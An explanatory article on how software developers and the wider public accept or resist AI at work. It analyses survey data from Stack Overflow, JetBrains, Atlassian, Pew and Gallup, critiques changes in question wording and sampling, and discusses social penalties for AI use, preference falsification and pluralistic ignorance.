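# Attitudes toward AI in software work, and the social reasons people accept or resist it

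## What does it mean to accept or resist AI at work, and how is it measured?

Generative AI is software, such as a chatbot, that produces text, code or images on request. It entered office work in the early 2020s, and software development is one of the occupations where it has spread furthest. Researchers, employers and pollsters have since tried to find out whether workers trust it, whether they use it because it helps or because their boss is watching, and what colleagues think of them for using or avoiding it. Some reactions concern how well the tools work, while others are social and concern status, careers and reputation. The two are hard to separate, partly because "accepting" AI can mean several things, and partly because every method of measuring acceptance misses some of those meanings.

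### The tools in a developer's day

Software developers use two main kinds of generative AI. A coding assistant suggests or writes code while the developer works. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) describes early assistants as built into the code editor, where they offered to complete the next lines and the developer accepted, changed or rejected each suggestion. A coding agent carries out a software task over many steps with little supervision. The developer describes a fault or a new feature in ordinary words, and the agent edits the project's files, runs the code and submits a pull request, which is a proposed change that colleagues review before it joins the shared code. Developers who use agents spend less time typing and more time giving instructions and checking results.

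By mid-2026, using coding agents at work was ordinary. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that, of more than 15,000 professional developers surveyed, 90% used them at work at least weekly and 68% daily. Most developers still limit what agents can do on their own. When Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, polled 1,100 developers and other professionals in April for *Agents on a leash* (2026), 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own, and 60% blocked agents from making unapproved changes.

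### Thinking, using, admitting, speaking

Those figures measure use, which is only one of four things that people tend to conflate under the word "acceptance". The others are a person's private opinion of AI, whether they admit to using it, and whether they voice their opinion.

Dorota, an invented developer, works for a payments company. She privately thinks that coding agents write clumsy code and that relying on them is making her a worse programmer. She still uses one every day because her employer has an AI mandate, a requirement that staff use AI, often tied to usage targets or performance reviews. On slow afternoons she has the agent rewrite code comments that nobody will read. This is performative use, meaning that she uses AI to be seen using it, not because it helps the task. When she sends code to Henrik, a senior colleague who thinks AI is for people who cannot program, she doesn't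 mention the agent in the description. When a director asks at the staff meeting how the new tools are going, she calls them a great help.

In an anonymous questionnaire, Dorota would appear sceptical of AI, but her employer's records would show that she uses it often. Henrik believes she works without it, and the director left thinking she was enthusiastic about it.

Real developers show at least some of these gaps. Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of more than 49,000 developers found that more of them were using AI tools while their trust in the tools was falling (*Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI*, 2025). Non-use is also a poor guide to opinion. For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026) interviewed 21 software professionals at a large Danish company a year after it began promoting AI. People who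 used AI little did so mostly because of compliance rules, tasks that did not suit the tools, and a lack of time to experiment. The researchers found little opposition to AI as such, but they did find strain among people who had accepted it, including a disturbed professional identity, which is a person's sense of what their occupation is, what it demands and why they are good at it.

### Two opposite risks to a reputation

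People have reasons to manage what others know of their AI use and their opinion of it, and the reasons pull in opposite directions.

When others know that someone used AI, they may rate that person's ability or effort lower, which researchers call a social evaluation penalty. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), in *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, found that employees expect others to see them as lazier and less competent if they get help from AI than if they get it from another source, and that people do rate such employees lower. But doubting AI can also make a person look backward, or disloyal to an employer that has invested in it. In October 2026, the technology journalist Cawley reported in *Many developers are using AI just to show off to their boss* that most developers feared losing their jobs if they did not use AI.

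Whether it is riskier to use AI or to avoid it depends on who is judging. *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* describes an experiment that Atlassian, which sells workplace software, ran in spring 2026. The company showed 961 American office workers the same email summarising a business proposal. Those who read a note that the writer had used AI were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the writer for a prominent project. Among participants whose own workplaces celebrated AI, however, the impression that the writer was lazy almost disappeared. Participants were not randomly assigned to workplaces, so this may be because companies that celebrate AI employ people who already like it. Molly Sands, who leads the Atlassian team, said that in the technology industry, people who don't use AI are the ones who have to explain themselves.

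Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, detected no penalty for AI use among 447 Microsoft engineers, nearly all of whom used AI to generate code. They also cite an earlier experiment at a large Chinese technology company, where the penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI. Evaluators are also harder on novices than on established professionals when they believe AI produced the work, according to research reviewed in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026).

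One person can face both risks at once. Dorota's manager would think less of her if she stopped using the agent, and Henrik would think less of her if he knew she had started. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) calls this a double bind, in which institutions encourage people to use powerful tools and peers may punish them for it.

### Three ways in which public and private views part

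Social scientists had names for most of what follows long before generative AI.

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give survey answers that make one look good. The psychologist Allen Edwards showed in the 1950s that the better a trait sounds, the more likely people are to claim it. In 1960 Douglas Crowne and David Marlowe published 33 statements for identifying respondents who want approval. On most topics researchers can guess the direction of the bias. People overstate how often they vote, for example, and understate how much they drink. The direction is much harder to guess for AI at work, because a developer whose firm celebrates AI has reason to overstate their use, while a freelancer whose clients distrust it has reason to understate theirs. Anonymity helps reduce the bias, and so do indirect questions, whose answers do not expose any one respondent.

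Preference falsification means publicly stating an opinion that differs from one's private one because of expected social costs. A private preference is what a person "would express in the absence of social pressures" (Kuran's 1995 book, quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*). The idea comes from the economist Timur Kuran's *Chameleon voters and public choice* (1987). In his model, people choose publicly which policy to support, weighing what they privately want, the pressure from rival camps, and the satisfaction of being honest. They misstate their wishes when the gain from doing so exceeds the cost, so a policy that few people favour in private can win strong public support. *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) applies the idea to revolutions. People who dislike a government hide it for as long as the opposition looks weak, so a regime that seems unshakeable can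 lose its support after a minor event.

Preference falsification covers less than its name suggests. Dorota falsifies a preference when she praises the tools at the staff meeting. If she had kept quiet, she would only have withheld it. When she leaves the agent out of the description she sends to Henrik, she is hiding that she used it, which is different from hiding what she thinks of it.

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most people privately hold a view but wrongly believe that most others do not. Floyd Allport and Daniel Katz introduced the term in 1931. In a well-known case from the 1980s, H. Wesley Perkins and Alan Berkowitz found that students at a small American college overestimated how much their fellow students drank. This can happen without anyone lying. If each of eight developers doubts a tool and sees the other seven nodding, all eight will conclude that they are alone, and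 their silence can lead others to stay quiet too. To demonstrate pluralistic ignorance, a researcher must measure both what members of a group think and what they suppose the others think, so a survey that collects only opinions cannot detect it.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Most of the numbers about developers come from opt-in surveys, whose respondents choose to take part and may not represent developers as a whole. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that Stack Overflow promotes its annual survey, the best known of these, mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see it. Interest in AI can also skew a sample. The organisers of the 2026 State of Web Dev AI survey, which 7,258 developers answered, acknowledge that developers who already use and care about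 AI are probably more likely to respond. beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* reproduces the passage.

Such surveys are good for detail, and for large changes over time if the questions and respondents stay much the same, but these often change. In 2026 Stack Overflow replaced a question about AI tools "in your development process" with one about AI tools or agents "in your role at work", and it changed how it identified professionals. Between its 2025 survey and its April poll, the share of respondents who used agents rose from 31% to 59%, yet the share who used no AI technology at all also rose, from 14% to 21%. Many people may have given up AI in those months, but more probably a different mix of people answered.

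JetBrains tries to correct for this with regional quotas and with weights, which count some answers more than others so that the sample resembles the developer population. One weight adjusts for how familiar respondents are with JetBrains products. Weighting can correct only the imbalances that the researchers thought to measure. JetBrains found 90% and Stack Overflow found 59%, only a few months apart. Part of the gap comes from the students, executives and academics in the Stack Overflow poll, but even among its full-stack developers, only 59% used agents at any frequency. The poll was small, and the two companies may not have meant the same thing by "agent", so neither figure is safe to quote alone.

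A probability sample, drawn at random from a population, lets researchers generalise with a known margin of error. For a share *p* among *n* respondents, the usual 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or some three percentage points for 1,000 people when *p* is one half. For 49,000 opt-in respondents the formula gives under half a point, but that figure is meaningless because the error comes from who answered, not how many did. Good random samples of developers are rare because nobody has a complete list of the world's developers to draw from. Pollsters can come closer for the workforce as a whole, and Gallup surveyed 23,717 American employees in February 2026. Even random sampling doesn't ensure that people answer frankly.

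Experiments can avoid some of these problems by not asking people for their opinion of AI. In a vignette experiment, people judge a described person or piece of work, with one detail varied at random. In Butler and colleagues' study at Microsoft, every engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code, with descriptions that randomly attributed each piece to a junior or very senior author who either had or had not used AI. Because the code stayed the same, any average difference in the ratings must come from the labels. The junior label lowered the ratings, but the AI label did not.

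The method isolates a cause very well, but the setting lacks much of the social context of real work. The reviewers had never met the author, never would, and lost nothing by judging carelessly. They may also have missed the label. The researchers did not ask each participant whether they had seen it, though reviewers' comments mentioned AI more often when the label was there (28 of 238 reviews against 7 of 236). If many reviewers missed it, the study would understate any penalty.

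Some experiments give participants a stake in their choices, so that acting on a prejudice can leave them worse off. Reif and colleagues ran a hiring task in which participants gained by choosing well, and those who did not use AI themselves hired AI users less often. For *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers did a paid job in which they could rely on AI, and they relied on it less when a human resources manager would see how much they had used it. Some of them later ranked 20 real workers, for money, by how well they expected each to perform, and could see each worker's accuracy and AI use. They ranked workers who had relied on AI lower, although they had just been judged in the same way themselves. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* describes a more direct test, in which participants could give up some of their own money to destroy the earnings of people who had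 used AI. Such behaviour is harder to fake than a survey answer. But the tasks are short, the sums are small and the people involved are strangers, so applying the results to a decision about promoting a long-time colleague requires some extrapolation.

Usage logs record what people did, regardless of how they want to appear to others. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) tracked tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers, including those who could have used a new agent but didn't. It measured first use separately from continued use, which it defined as activity on at least five of the first 14 days. Engineers whose direct manager used the agent had 82% higher odds of trying it, but only 22% higher odds of continuing to use it. When more than a quarter of the colleagues under the same senior manager were using the agent, an engineer's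 odds of trying it were about three times as high as when none were. The logs don't show why, but the engineers may have learned from their colleagues, wanted to fit in, or worked on similar problems.

Public code records are a weaker measure because they capture only AI use that leaves a mark. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) traced such marks and found that AI's share of commits (saved changes to code) rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026 in the projects it covered. This is far below 90%, but it is a share of changes, not people. A developer who deletes the mark also looks the same as one who never used AI, an objection Murphy-Hill and colleagues raise against all studies of this kind. Company logs miss some use too, such as a chatbot on a private phone.

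Interviews are the best way to find out why people accept or resist AI. Alami and colleagues learned from 21 interviews that a person may welcome AI and still feel anxious about answering for code they did not write. A questionnaire would have caught this only if its author had thought to ask. They also checked their findings with 12 participants. But interviews with 21 people at one Danish company cannot show what percentage of software workers share a view. Interviewees may also adjust their answers because they are talking to a stranger about their employer.

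Finally, many of the figures come from organisations that sell AI tools or advice about them. The JetBrains article that reports the 90% also recommends the company's own agents. Atlassian sells AI tools and concludes that leaders should celebrate AI use. Microsoft owns GitHub Copilot, and its researchers studied Microsoft engineers. This doesn't make the numbers false, and Atlassian did publish an unwelcome result about honesty. But sellers benefit when adoption looks universal, because buyers are more likely to adopt AI if they think everyone else has. Sellers also decide which questions to ask and which answers to publish.

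## What do software developers say about AI?

Stack Overflow has asked developers about AI in each of its annual surveys since 2023. The share with a favourable view of AI tools was 77% in 2023, 72% in 2024, 60% in 2025 and 62% in 2026. The share using the tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). The apparent trend of fast adoption, with approval falling and then levelling off, is shaky because Stack Overflow appears to have changed who saw the question and certainly changed the answer options.

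### Favourable views from 2023 to 2026

Until 2025 the survey asked people how favourable they were towards using AI tools in their development workflow. The headline figure combines the most favourable answers on the scale, a Stack Overflow analyst told VentureBeat (*Stack Overflow survey reveals growing gen AI usage among developers*, 2024). The 77% figure comes from the 2023 survey, which had about 90,000 responses according to Stack Overflow's *Annual Developer Survey Finds 77% of Developers Favorable of AI Tools* (2023). The full answers for the next three years, below, come from Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) and *Developer Survey 2026* (2026).

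| View of using AI tools | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very favourable | 23.6% | 22.9% | 31.6% |
| Favourable ("somewhat favourable" in 2026) | 48.3% | 36.8% | 30.4% |
| Indifferent ("neutral" in 2026) | 18.7% | 17.6% | 15.3% |
| Unfavourable ("somewhat unfavourable" in 2026) | 5.2% | 10.8% | 14.6% |
| Very unfavourable | 1.2% | 9.6% | 6.9% |
| Unsure | 3.0% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| People who answered this question | 45,873 | 33,412 | 14,428 |
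| People who took the survey | about 65,000 | 49,009 | 30,903 |

Fewer than half of the people who took Stack Overflow's 2026 survey answered the question about their view of AI. Of those who did, 62.0% were favourable and 21.5% unfavourable. Stack Overflow presents this as a rise in favourable views, but a two-point increase means little in an opt-in survey that had over a third fewer respondents than the year before.

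Strength of feeling changed more. The share who were very favourable rose from 22.9% to 31.6%, though some of that rise is probably due to a change in the labels. The second answer went from "favourable" to the weaker "somewhat favourable", so some people who would have chosen the old version may have moved up to the top answer. The same relabelling should have enlarged the very unfavourable group, but that group shrank. Either the strongest opponents have softened a little or they have stopped taking the survey.

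Among people who use AI every day, 71% viewed it favourably, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). Even in this group, nearly three in ten were neutral, unsure or unfavourable.

### How much of the 2025 fall was real?

Between 2024 and 2025, favourable views of AI fell by 12 points and unfavourable views rose from 6.4% to 20.4%. In October 2026, Stack Overflow attributed the change to novelty wearing off as people ran into inaccurate or confusing output. The novelty may well have worn off, but the counts suggest a more mundane cause for much of the drop.

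In 2024, the question on favourability seems to have been shown only to developers who used AI tools or planned to. Of the 60,907 people who said whether they used AI tools, 75.6% did or planned to, which is about 46,000 people, and 45,873 answered the question on favourability. In 2025, 33,662 people answered the question on use and 33,412 the one on favourability, so the second group included the 16.2% who neither used AI nor planned to, few of whom probably viewed it favourably.

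The published figures put bounds on this effect. If none of the refusers held a favourable view, then all the favourable answers, 59.7% of the total, came from the other 83.8% of respondents, and about 71% of that group was favourable. The 2024 figure was 72%, so on this assumption opinion among users and would-be users hardly changed. If one refuser in five was favourable, the figure is about 67%, a fall of four or five points. The fall was the full 12 points only if refusers were as favourable as everyone else. Stack Overflow publishes each respondent's answers, as Our World in Data notes, so anyone could calculate the true figure.

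Another question provides a rough check. In 2024, 36% of users thought AI tools handled complex tasks well or fairly well, and 43% thought they handled them badly. In 2025 the survey added an answer for people who did not use AI for complex tasks or did not know, and 17% chose it. Excluding those people, 36% again gave a good rating and 48% a bad one. Views of the tools had worsened, mostly because people moved from middle ratings to bad ones. The check is rough because the new answer will also have drawn users who had tried AI on complex tasks and given up.

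It is unclear who saw the favourability question in 2026. On the accompanying trust question, 74 of 14,304 people (0.5%) chose the option for those who were unsure or did not use AI tools, whereas 21.5% of respondents to the 2025 survey did not use them. If the 2026 count included few non-users, the 62% who were favourable should be compared with the 72% of 2024, not the 60% of 2025. Favour among users would then have fallen by up to ten points in two years, rather than recovering slightly as Stack Overflow reported.

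### Why the trust figures cannot be compared

In 2025 Stack Overflow asked developers how much they trusted the accuracy of AI output. About 33% trusted it and 46% distrusted it, and only 3% of all respondents trusted it "highly". A year earlier, 43% had trusted it and 30% had distrusted it. Stack Overflow focused its publicity on this change in *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025). Here too, the group answering the question had widened. The 2024 response count matches current AI users only, while the 2025 count covers almost all respondents, including the 21.5% who did not use AI. If every one of those non-users distrusted it, about 31% of users did, which is close to the 2024 figure.

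In 2025, 78.5% of respondents used AI and 45.7% distrusted its accuracy, so at least 24% must have done both.

In 2026 the question changed to how much people trusted the output of AI tools or agents in their workflow. The answer options changed from a scale between trust and distrust to statements about when a person trusts the output.

| Answer in 2026 | People | Share | In the 87%? |
|---|---|---|---|
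| Trusts it when the output is easy to verify | 6,872 | 48.0% | Yes |
| Trusts it for many tasks, but not for important decisions | 2,329 | 16.3% | Yes |
| Trusts it for low-risk tasks only | 2,326 | 16.3% | Yes |
| Trusts it for many tasks, important decisions included | 949 | 6.6% | Yes |
| Does not trust it for most work tasks | 1,754 | 12.3% | No |
| Not sure, or does not use AI | 74 | 0.5% | No |

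Stack Overflow announced that more than 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI, which it called a huge increase from 31% the year before. The 87% is the sum of the first four rows (48.0 + 16.3 + 16.3 + 6.6 = 87.2). More than half of these respondents trust the output when they can easily check it, which a person can say even of a source they think is often wrong. Dorota, the invented developer who finds her agent's code clumsy, reads every line before she submits it. With the same opinion of AI in both years, she would have ticked "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and been among the 87% in 2026.

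The share of developers who trust AI depends on which answers are counted. The two groups who trust it for many tasks add up to 23%, and the group that would let it into important decisions is 7%. The old scale had an option for people who highly distrusted AI, while the most negative option on the new list is not trusting it for most work tasks. The two years therefore measure different things, and no adjustment can make their results comparable.

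Even the starting point of the "huge increase" is uncertain. Stack Overflow's 2025 results page gives 33%, its blog post that year gave 29%, and the 2026 page gives 31%. The 2025 survey also asked people to imagine that AI could do most coding and to say when they would still want a person's help. The 75% who ticked "When I don't trust AI's answers" were misreported in the press release as three quarters of users not trusting AI answers, but someone who trusts AI nearly all the time could tick that option.

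Stack Overflow has a commercial interest in both distrust of AI and growing use of it. It sells companies a system for storing their staff's knowledge and presents its site as a human check on AI, and it also licenses its data to firms that build AI. This does not discredit the raw survey counts, which it publishes in full, but they are a better guide than its commentary on them.

### Opinion of AI in general

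Developers look more divided when the question goes beyond their own tools. Devographics, which runs several annual surveys of web developers, questioned 5,463 people for *State of Devs 2026* (2026) between 5 July and 5 September 2026. It asked about AI for the first time in this series, and respondents rated their overall opinion on a nine-step scale from 100% negative to 100% positive.

The overview, by the researcher Miranda Heath, reports that 49% of respondents were positive and 42% negative, but the counts published beneath it differ slightly. Of the 4,866 people who answered, 2,422 (49.8%) chose one of the four positive steps, 1,914 (39.3%) one of the four negative steps, and 530 (10.9%) the neutral one. Dividing by all 5,463 respondents does not produce 42% either. The counts are the safer source, since anybody can add them up, so the split is about 50% positive to 39% negative.

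Responses across the full scale only partly support Heath's description of these views as heavily polarised. About 35% of developers chose neutral or the step on either side of it, and fewer than 10% chose one of the two extremes. The most common answer was "positive", chosen by 1,087 people. At the extremes, however, more people were entirely negative (314) than entirely positive (150).

Question wording probably explains much of the gap between this result and Stack Overflow's 62% to 21.5%. Stack Overflow asked about AI tools in a person's own work, while "overall opinion regarding AI" also covers views on AI's effects on the job market, the internet, or illustrators. A developer may like using a coding assistant and still wish it had never been invented, and each survey records only one of those attitudes.

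### What developers like and what they complain about

Developers mainly praise coding agents for speed. Of the 12,823 people who rated the effects of agents in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 70% agreed that agents cut the time they spent on particular tasks, and 69% agreed that agents made them more productive. Only 37% thought agents had improved the quality of their code, while 30% disagreed. Only 17% thought agents had improved collaboration in their team, while 42% disagreed. The ratings probably overstate the benefits, because they came mostly from people who had chosen to use agents, and only 31% of respondents used them at the time.

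In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 66% of developers named AI solutions that are "almost right, but not quite" as a frustration, and 45% said debugging AI-generated code took more time. (Stack Overflow's blog post about the survey swapped these two percentages.) A fifth said they had become less confident in their own problem-solving. Only 4% reported no problems.

Errors in code that is almost right are hard to catch because the code looks finished. When code fails at once, the developer knows where to look, but code that runs and gives the wrong total on the last day of the month may reach customers before anyone reads it closely. Developers' plans for using AI are consistent with this risk. In 2025, 76% did not plan to use AI to release and monitor software, and 59% did not plan to use it to commit and review code, compared with only 29% for writing code. The tools were much stronger by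 2026, but the order of tasks was similar. Stack Overflow reported that 67% of developers used AI to generate code in areas they already knew, 61% to debug, and 20% to deploy, run or repair live systems.

Developers' reluctance here is about particular jobs, and it depends on how serious a mistake would be and how easy it would be to catch. A single figure for trust hides this, which is the one good argument for the 2026 question, although its results cannot be compared with those from the old one.

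### Atlassian and the disappearing hours

Some surveys ask developers to estimate how much time AI saves them. Atlassian has done so for three years. In *The State of Developer Experience in 2025* (2025), it reported that 68% of developers saved more than ten hours a week with generative AI. In the 2026 edition, the share fell to 26% according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), or 25% according to a Swiss report on the same study, Inside IT's *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026).

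The two years may not be comparable, because the samples differ even though the company and the threshold are the same. For *State of Developer Experience Report 2025* (2025), the polling firm Wakefield Research surveyed 3,500 developers and managers. For the 2026 edition, Atlassian surveyed just over 1,100 practitioners and about 400 leaders, and Inside IT's account gives neither the wording of the question nor how Atlassian found the respondents. The smaller sample alone cannot explain a drop of 42 points, but a different kind of respondent or a differently worded question could explain a lot of it.

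The results from earlier years are reason enough to doubt the reported time savings. Atlassian's own *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* notes that only 38% of developers reported saving any time with AI in 2024, compared with 99% in 2025. It is hard to believe that two thirds of developers gained ten hours, a quarter of an ordinary working week, within a year of most of them gaining nothing, and that most of them then lost it again while the tools improved. In the same period, daily use of agents among Stack Overflow's respondents rose from 14% to 37%. The swings in reported savings probably reflect developers' changing impressions of how much time they save, along with any changes in the survey.

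Those impressions may have become more realistic. In 2026, 87% of Atlassian's practitioners still said that AI helped them write and ship code faster, but 65% reported extra work reviewing what it produced. Only 28% reported noticeably less friction in their work than before AI. Inside IT reports that 72% had more friction, but that figure covers everyone else, presumably including some who noticed no difference. Developers who forget the reviewing will overstate the saving, and they are less likely to forget it after doing it for a year. This makes the direction of the fall believable, though the caveats still apply to its size.

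Atlassian's survey also suggests a reason employees might inflate such an estimate. About 60% of practitioners said their leaders treated AI use as a sign of productivity. Workers with such leaders have some reason to describe the tools as a great success, even in a questionnaire their leaders will never see. Developers were already uneasy about measurement. In JetBrains' *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025), which covered 24,534 developers, 66% doubted or were unsure that current metrics reflected what they contributed.

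### Who answers, and what they have just been asked

All of these surveys are opt-in, and self-selection can push their results either way. Stack Overflow finds most of its respondents through its own website. In 2026, 64% said they now visited the site less for simple questions, which chatbots can answer. Developers who have switched to chatbots completely no longer see the invitation, so the survey probably misses some of the keenest users, which would make opinion of AI look worse than it is. Responses have fallen from about 90,000 to 30,903 since 2023, so the survey could be missing many of these users.

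In *The 2026 Developer Survey is now open (for human developers only)!* (2026), Stack Overflow named AI as the concern of the moment and asked readers whether they were "AI-pilled", curious, wary or "sharpening pitchforks as a neo-Luddite". This invitation appeals to people with strong feelings. A developer who uses an assistant for an hour a day and finds the debate tedious has less reason to respond, so the survey is likely to include too few neutral people and make developers look more divided than they are. The survey, which Stack Overflow admitted was long, had 103 questions, and those who finished it probably cared more about its subjects than those who gave up.

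Overall trust also depends on which countries respondents come from. In 2025, 56% of respondents in India trusted AI tools, against 28% in the United States and 22% in Germany. If India's share of the sample rose by ten percentage points and Germany's fell by ten, overall trust would rise by more than three points without anyone changing their mind. Changes in the mix of experience and roles could also shift the total. Even JetBrains, which weights its results, warned in 2025 that some bias might remain.

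The order of survey questions can change what people say about AI, because each answer influences the next. Stack Overflow's 2024 and 2025 results list the question on use directly before the one on favourability. If people answered in that order, those who had just ticked "daily" may have felt some pressure to be consistent by approving of AI, and those who had just refused it may have felt some pressure to disapprove. This would widen the gap between users and non-users but leave the overall average roughly unchanged, so a figure like 2026's 71% for daily users may be a little high if that year's survey used the same order.

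State of Devs may have a different bias, caused by question order. Its results present careers and workplaces before AI, including questions about layoffs, bad management and burnout, and two thirds of those who answered about their mental state reported less motivation for work. People who have just answered such questions are likely to be in a worse mood when they judge AI, which many blame for job insecurity. If the questionnaire used the same order, the 39% who were negative about AI is probably somewhat too high. A survey can measure this effect by asking a random half of its respondents the AI questions first.

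Without such a test, the next best evidence comes from developers recruited elsewhere. The 2025 annual survey of developers who use Solidity, a programming language for software that runs on blockchains, drew 1,095 responses from 87 countries. Much of these developers' code handles money directly, so they have more reason than most to be careful. Of those surveyed, 88% used AI at least monthly and 45% distrusted its output, compared with 46% in Stack Overflow's survey that year. This means at least 33% of the Solidity respondents regularly used tools whose output they distrusted.

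## How do other workers and the public see AI at work?

Unlike the developer surveys, several 2026 polls of American workers and the public used probability samples. Most drew on panels of people whom pollsters recruit at random and survey repeatedly. A panel is still not a perfect cross-section. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 adults by Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation. Of the panel members invited, 87% took part, but the response rate falls to 3% after counting everyone who had declined to join the panel or had since dropped out.

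### How many people use AI at work

In August 2026, 16% of American employees used AI in their role every day, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The share using it at least a few times a year was 21% in 2023, when Gallup began asking, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026) found similar results using a separate panel. The market research company surveyed 1,533 people in the labour force in June for Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive think tank. Among employed people, 17% used AI at work at least daily, 29% at least a few times a week, and 36% never. Of those who used it at least a few times a month, 51% said this was mostly or entirely their own choice, and 14% said it was mostly or entirely because their employer required it.

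Results differ when surveys ask other questions. In Pew's February survey, 38% of employed adults said they used chatbots for tasks at work. In September 2025, Pew had asked 5,010 workers how much of their work was done with AI, and only 21% said at least some of it was. A worker who has a chatbot tidy up an email once a month could count as a user in the February survey but not in the September one. Results can also differ when the questions are similar. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) put daily use at work at 23% in November 2025, while Gallup's figure for that autumn was 12%. Gallup's figure is safer to rely on because it comes from more than 22,000 workers, and NORC polled 1,090 adults, some of whom presumably had no job.

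Developers use AI at work far more than employees overall. JetBrains found that 90% of developers used coding agents at least weekly, compared with 32% of all employees who used AI of any kind that often. The samples differ in quality, but that could hardly explain so large a gap. Gallup's closest group to developers is the technology industry, where 44% of employees used AI daily, but that group also includes accountants and salespeople. Daily use was 29% in finance, 24% in professional services and between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries.

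### Worry and hope

Pew regularly asks Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). The more-concerned share was 37% in 2021, and nearly all of the rise happened between December 2022 and August 2023 (Pew Research Center, 2026, *American Trends Panel Wave 195*), when ChatGPT was new. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since then, although it has kept rising among adults under 30.

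Pew's question makes people weigh their concern about AI against their excitement. For *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University called random phone numbers in March and asked 1,397 adults about each feeling separately. 80% were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35% were very or somewhat excited, so at least 15% were both.

Most Americans also think AI is moving too fast. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% of 2,140 adults held this view in a September poll by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Pew found 63% in February.

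Some of these answers are about AI other than office software. When Pew asked people what kind of AI came to mind first, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, said he could imagine self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night.

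Developers seem more positive about AI than the public, but it is hard to say by how much because the surveys asked different questions. In the State of Devs survey, 50% of developers had a positive overall opinion of AI and 39% had a negative one. In Pew's survey, 16% of respondents expected AI to be good for society over the next 20 years and 40% expected it to be bad. Pew also let people answer that the good and bad would be equal, while State of Devs asked for developers' current opinion.

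Americans are also more worried about AI than people in many other countries. In a spring 2025 Pew survey of adults in 25 countries, 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with a median of 34% across the countries surveyed. The Next Web's *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (2026) cites a European Commission survey in which fear of displacement was highest among younger, poorer and less educated workers.

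### AI for the country and AI for oneself

People are more hopeful about AI's effect on their own job than on everyone else's. The best evidence is the Ipsos survey, which asked the same people about their own job, their line of work and workers across the economy. The table compares its results with those from Pew's February questions and one question from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. The centre surveyed a panel of 1,320 adults in June and July.

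| What AI will affect | Poll | Better | Worse | No effect, or equally good and bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One's own job | Ipsos | 34% | 30%, including 6% who expect AI to replace it | 34% |
| One's own line of work (effect now) | Ipsos | 36% | 28% | 34% |
| Oneself, over 20 years | Gottfried and colleagues | 23% | 31% | 27% |
| Society, over 20 years | Gottfried and colleagues | 16% | 40% | 31% |
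| Workers' experience across the US economy | Ipsos | 30% | 67% | Not offered |
| Employment and jobs, over 10 years | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 12% | 58% | 23% |

Part of the contrast comes from how Ipsos designed its questions. The question about the economy offered only two answers, and the negative one combined lost jobs with more pressure to be productive. The question about people's own jobs also let them say that AI would have no effect, and a third did. Among those who expected an effect, 53% thought AI would improve their job. The equivalent figure for the economy is 31%, so a gap of 22 points remains.

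Of the employed respondents, 68% expected AI to improve their own job or leave it unchanged, while 67% of the whole sample expected it to make things worse for workers in general. At least about a third must have held both views.

People can expect AI to eliminate jobs without expecting to lose their own. In Pew's June survey, 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. If AI eliminated six in every hundred jobs, those adults would be right, and so would the great majority of workers who expected to keep their jobs.

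The Quinnipiac poll found a similar split. Seven in ten adults expected fewer job opportunities, with almost no difference between white-collar and blue-collar workers, but only 30% of employed adults were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete. In April 2025, the figures were 56% and 21%. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, suggested that people find it easier to predict a tougher job market than to picture themselves losing out in it. Another possible explanation is that workers know their own tasks first-hand but know the economy mainly from the news. The polls cannot distinguish between these explanations.

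The share of people who fear for their own job also depends on what counts as a threat. In February and March, Annenberg asked about losing a job or having hours cut because of AI, and 29% of all adults were worried. Since 30% of the sample were not working, that is about 41% of those with a job. The figure is higher again when polls ask about the household, since many households have more than one earner. The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 adults.

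The two developer surveys showed a similar contrast, but they had different respondents. Ipsos asked the same people all its questions, so differences between respondents cannot explain its result.

### Do people who use AI more like it more?

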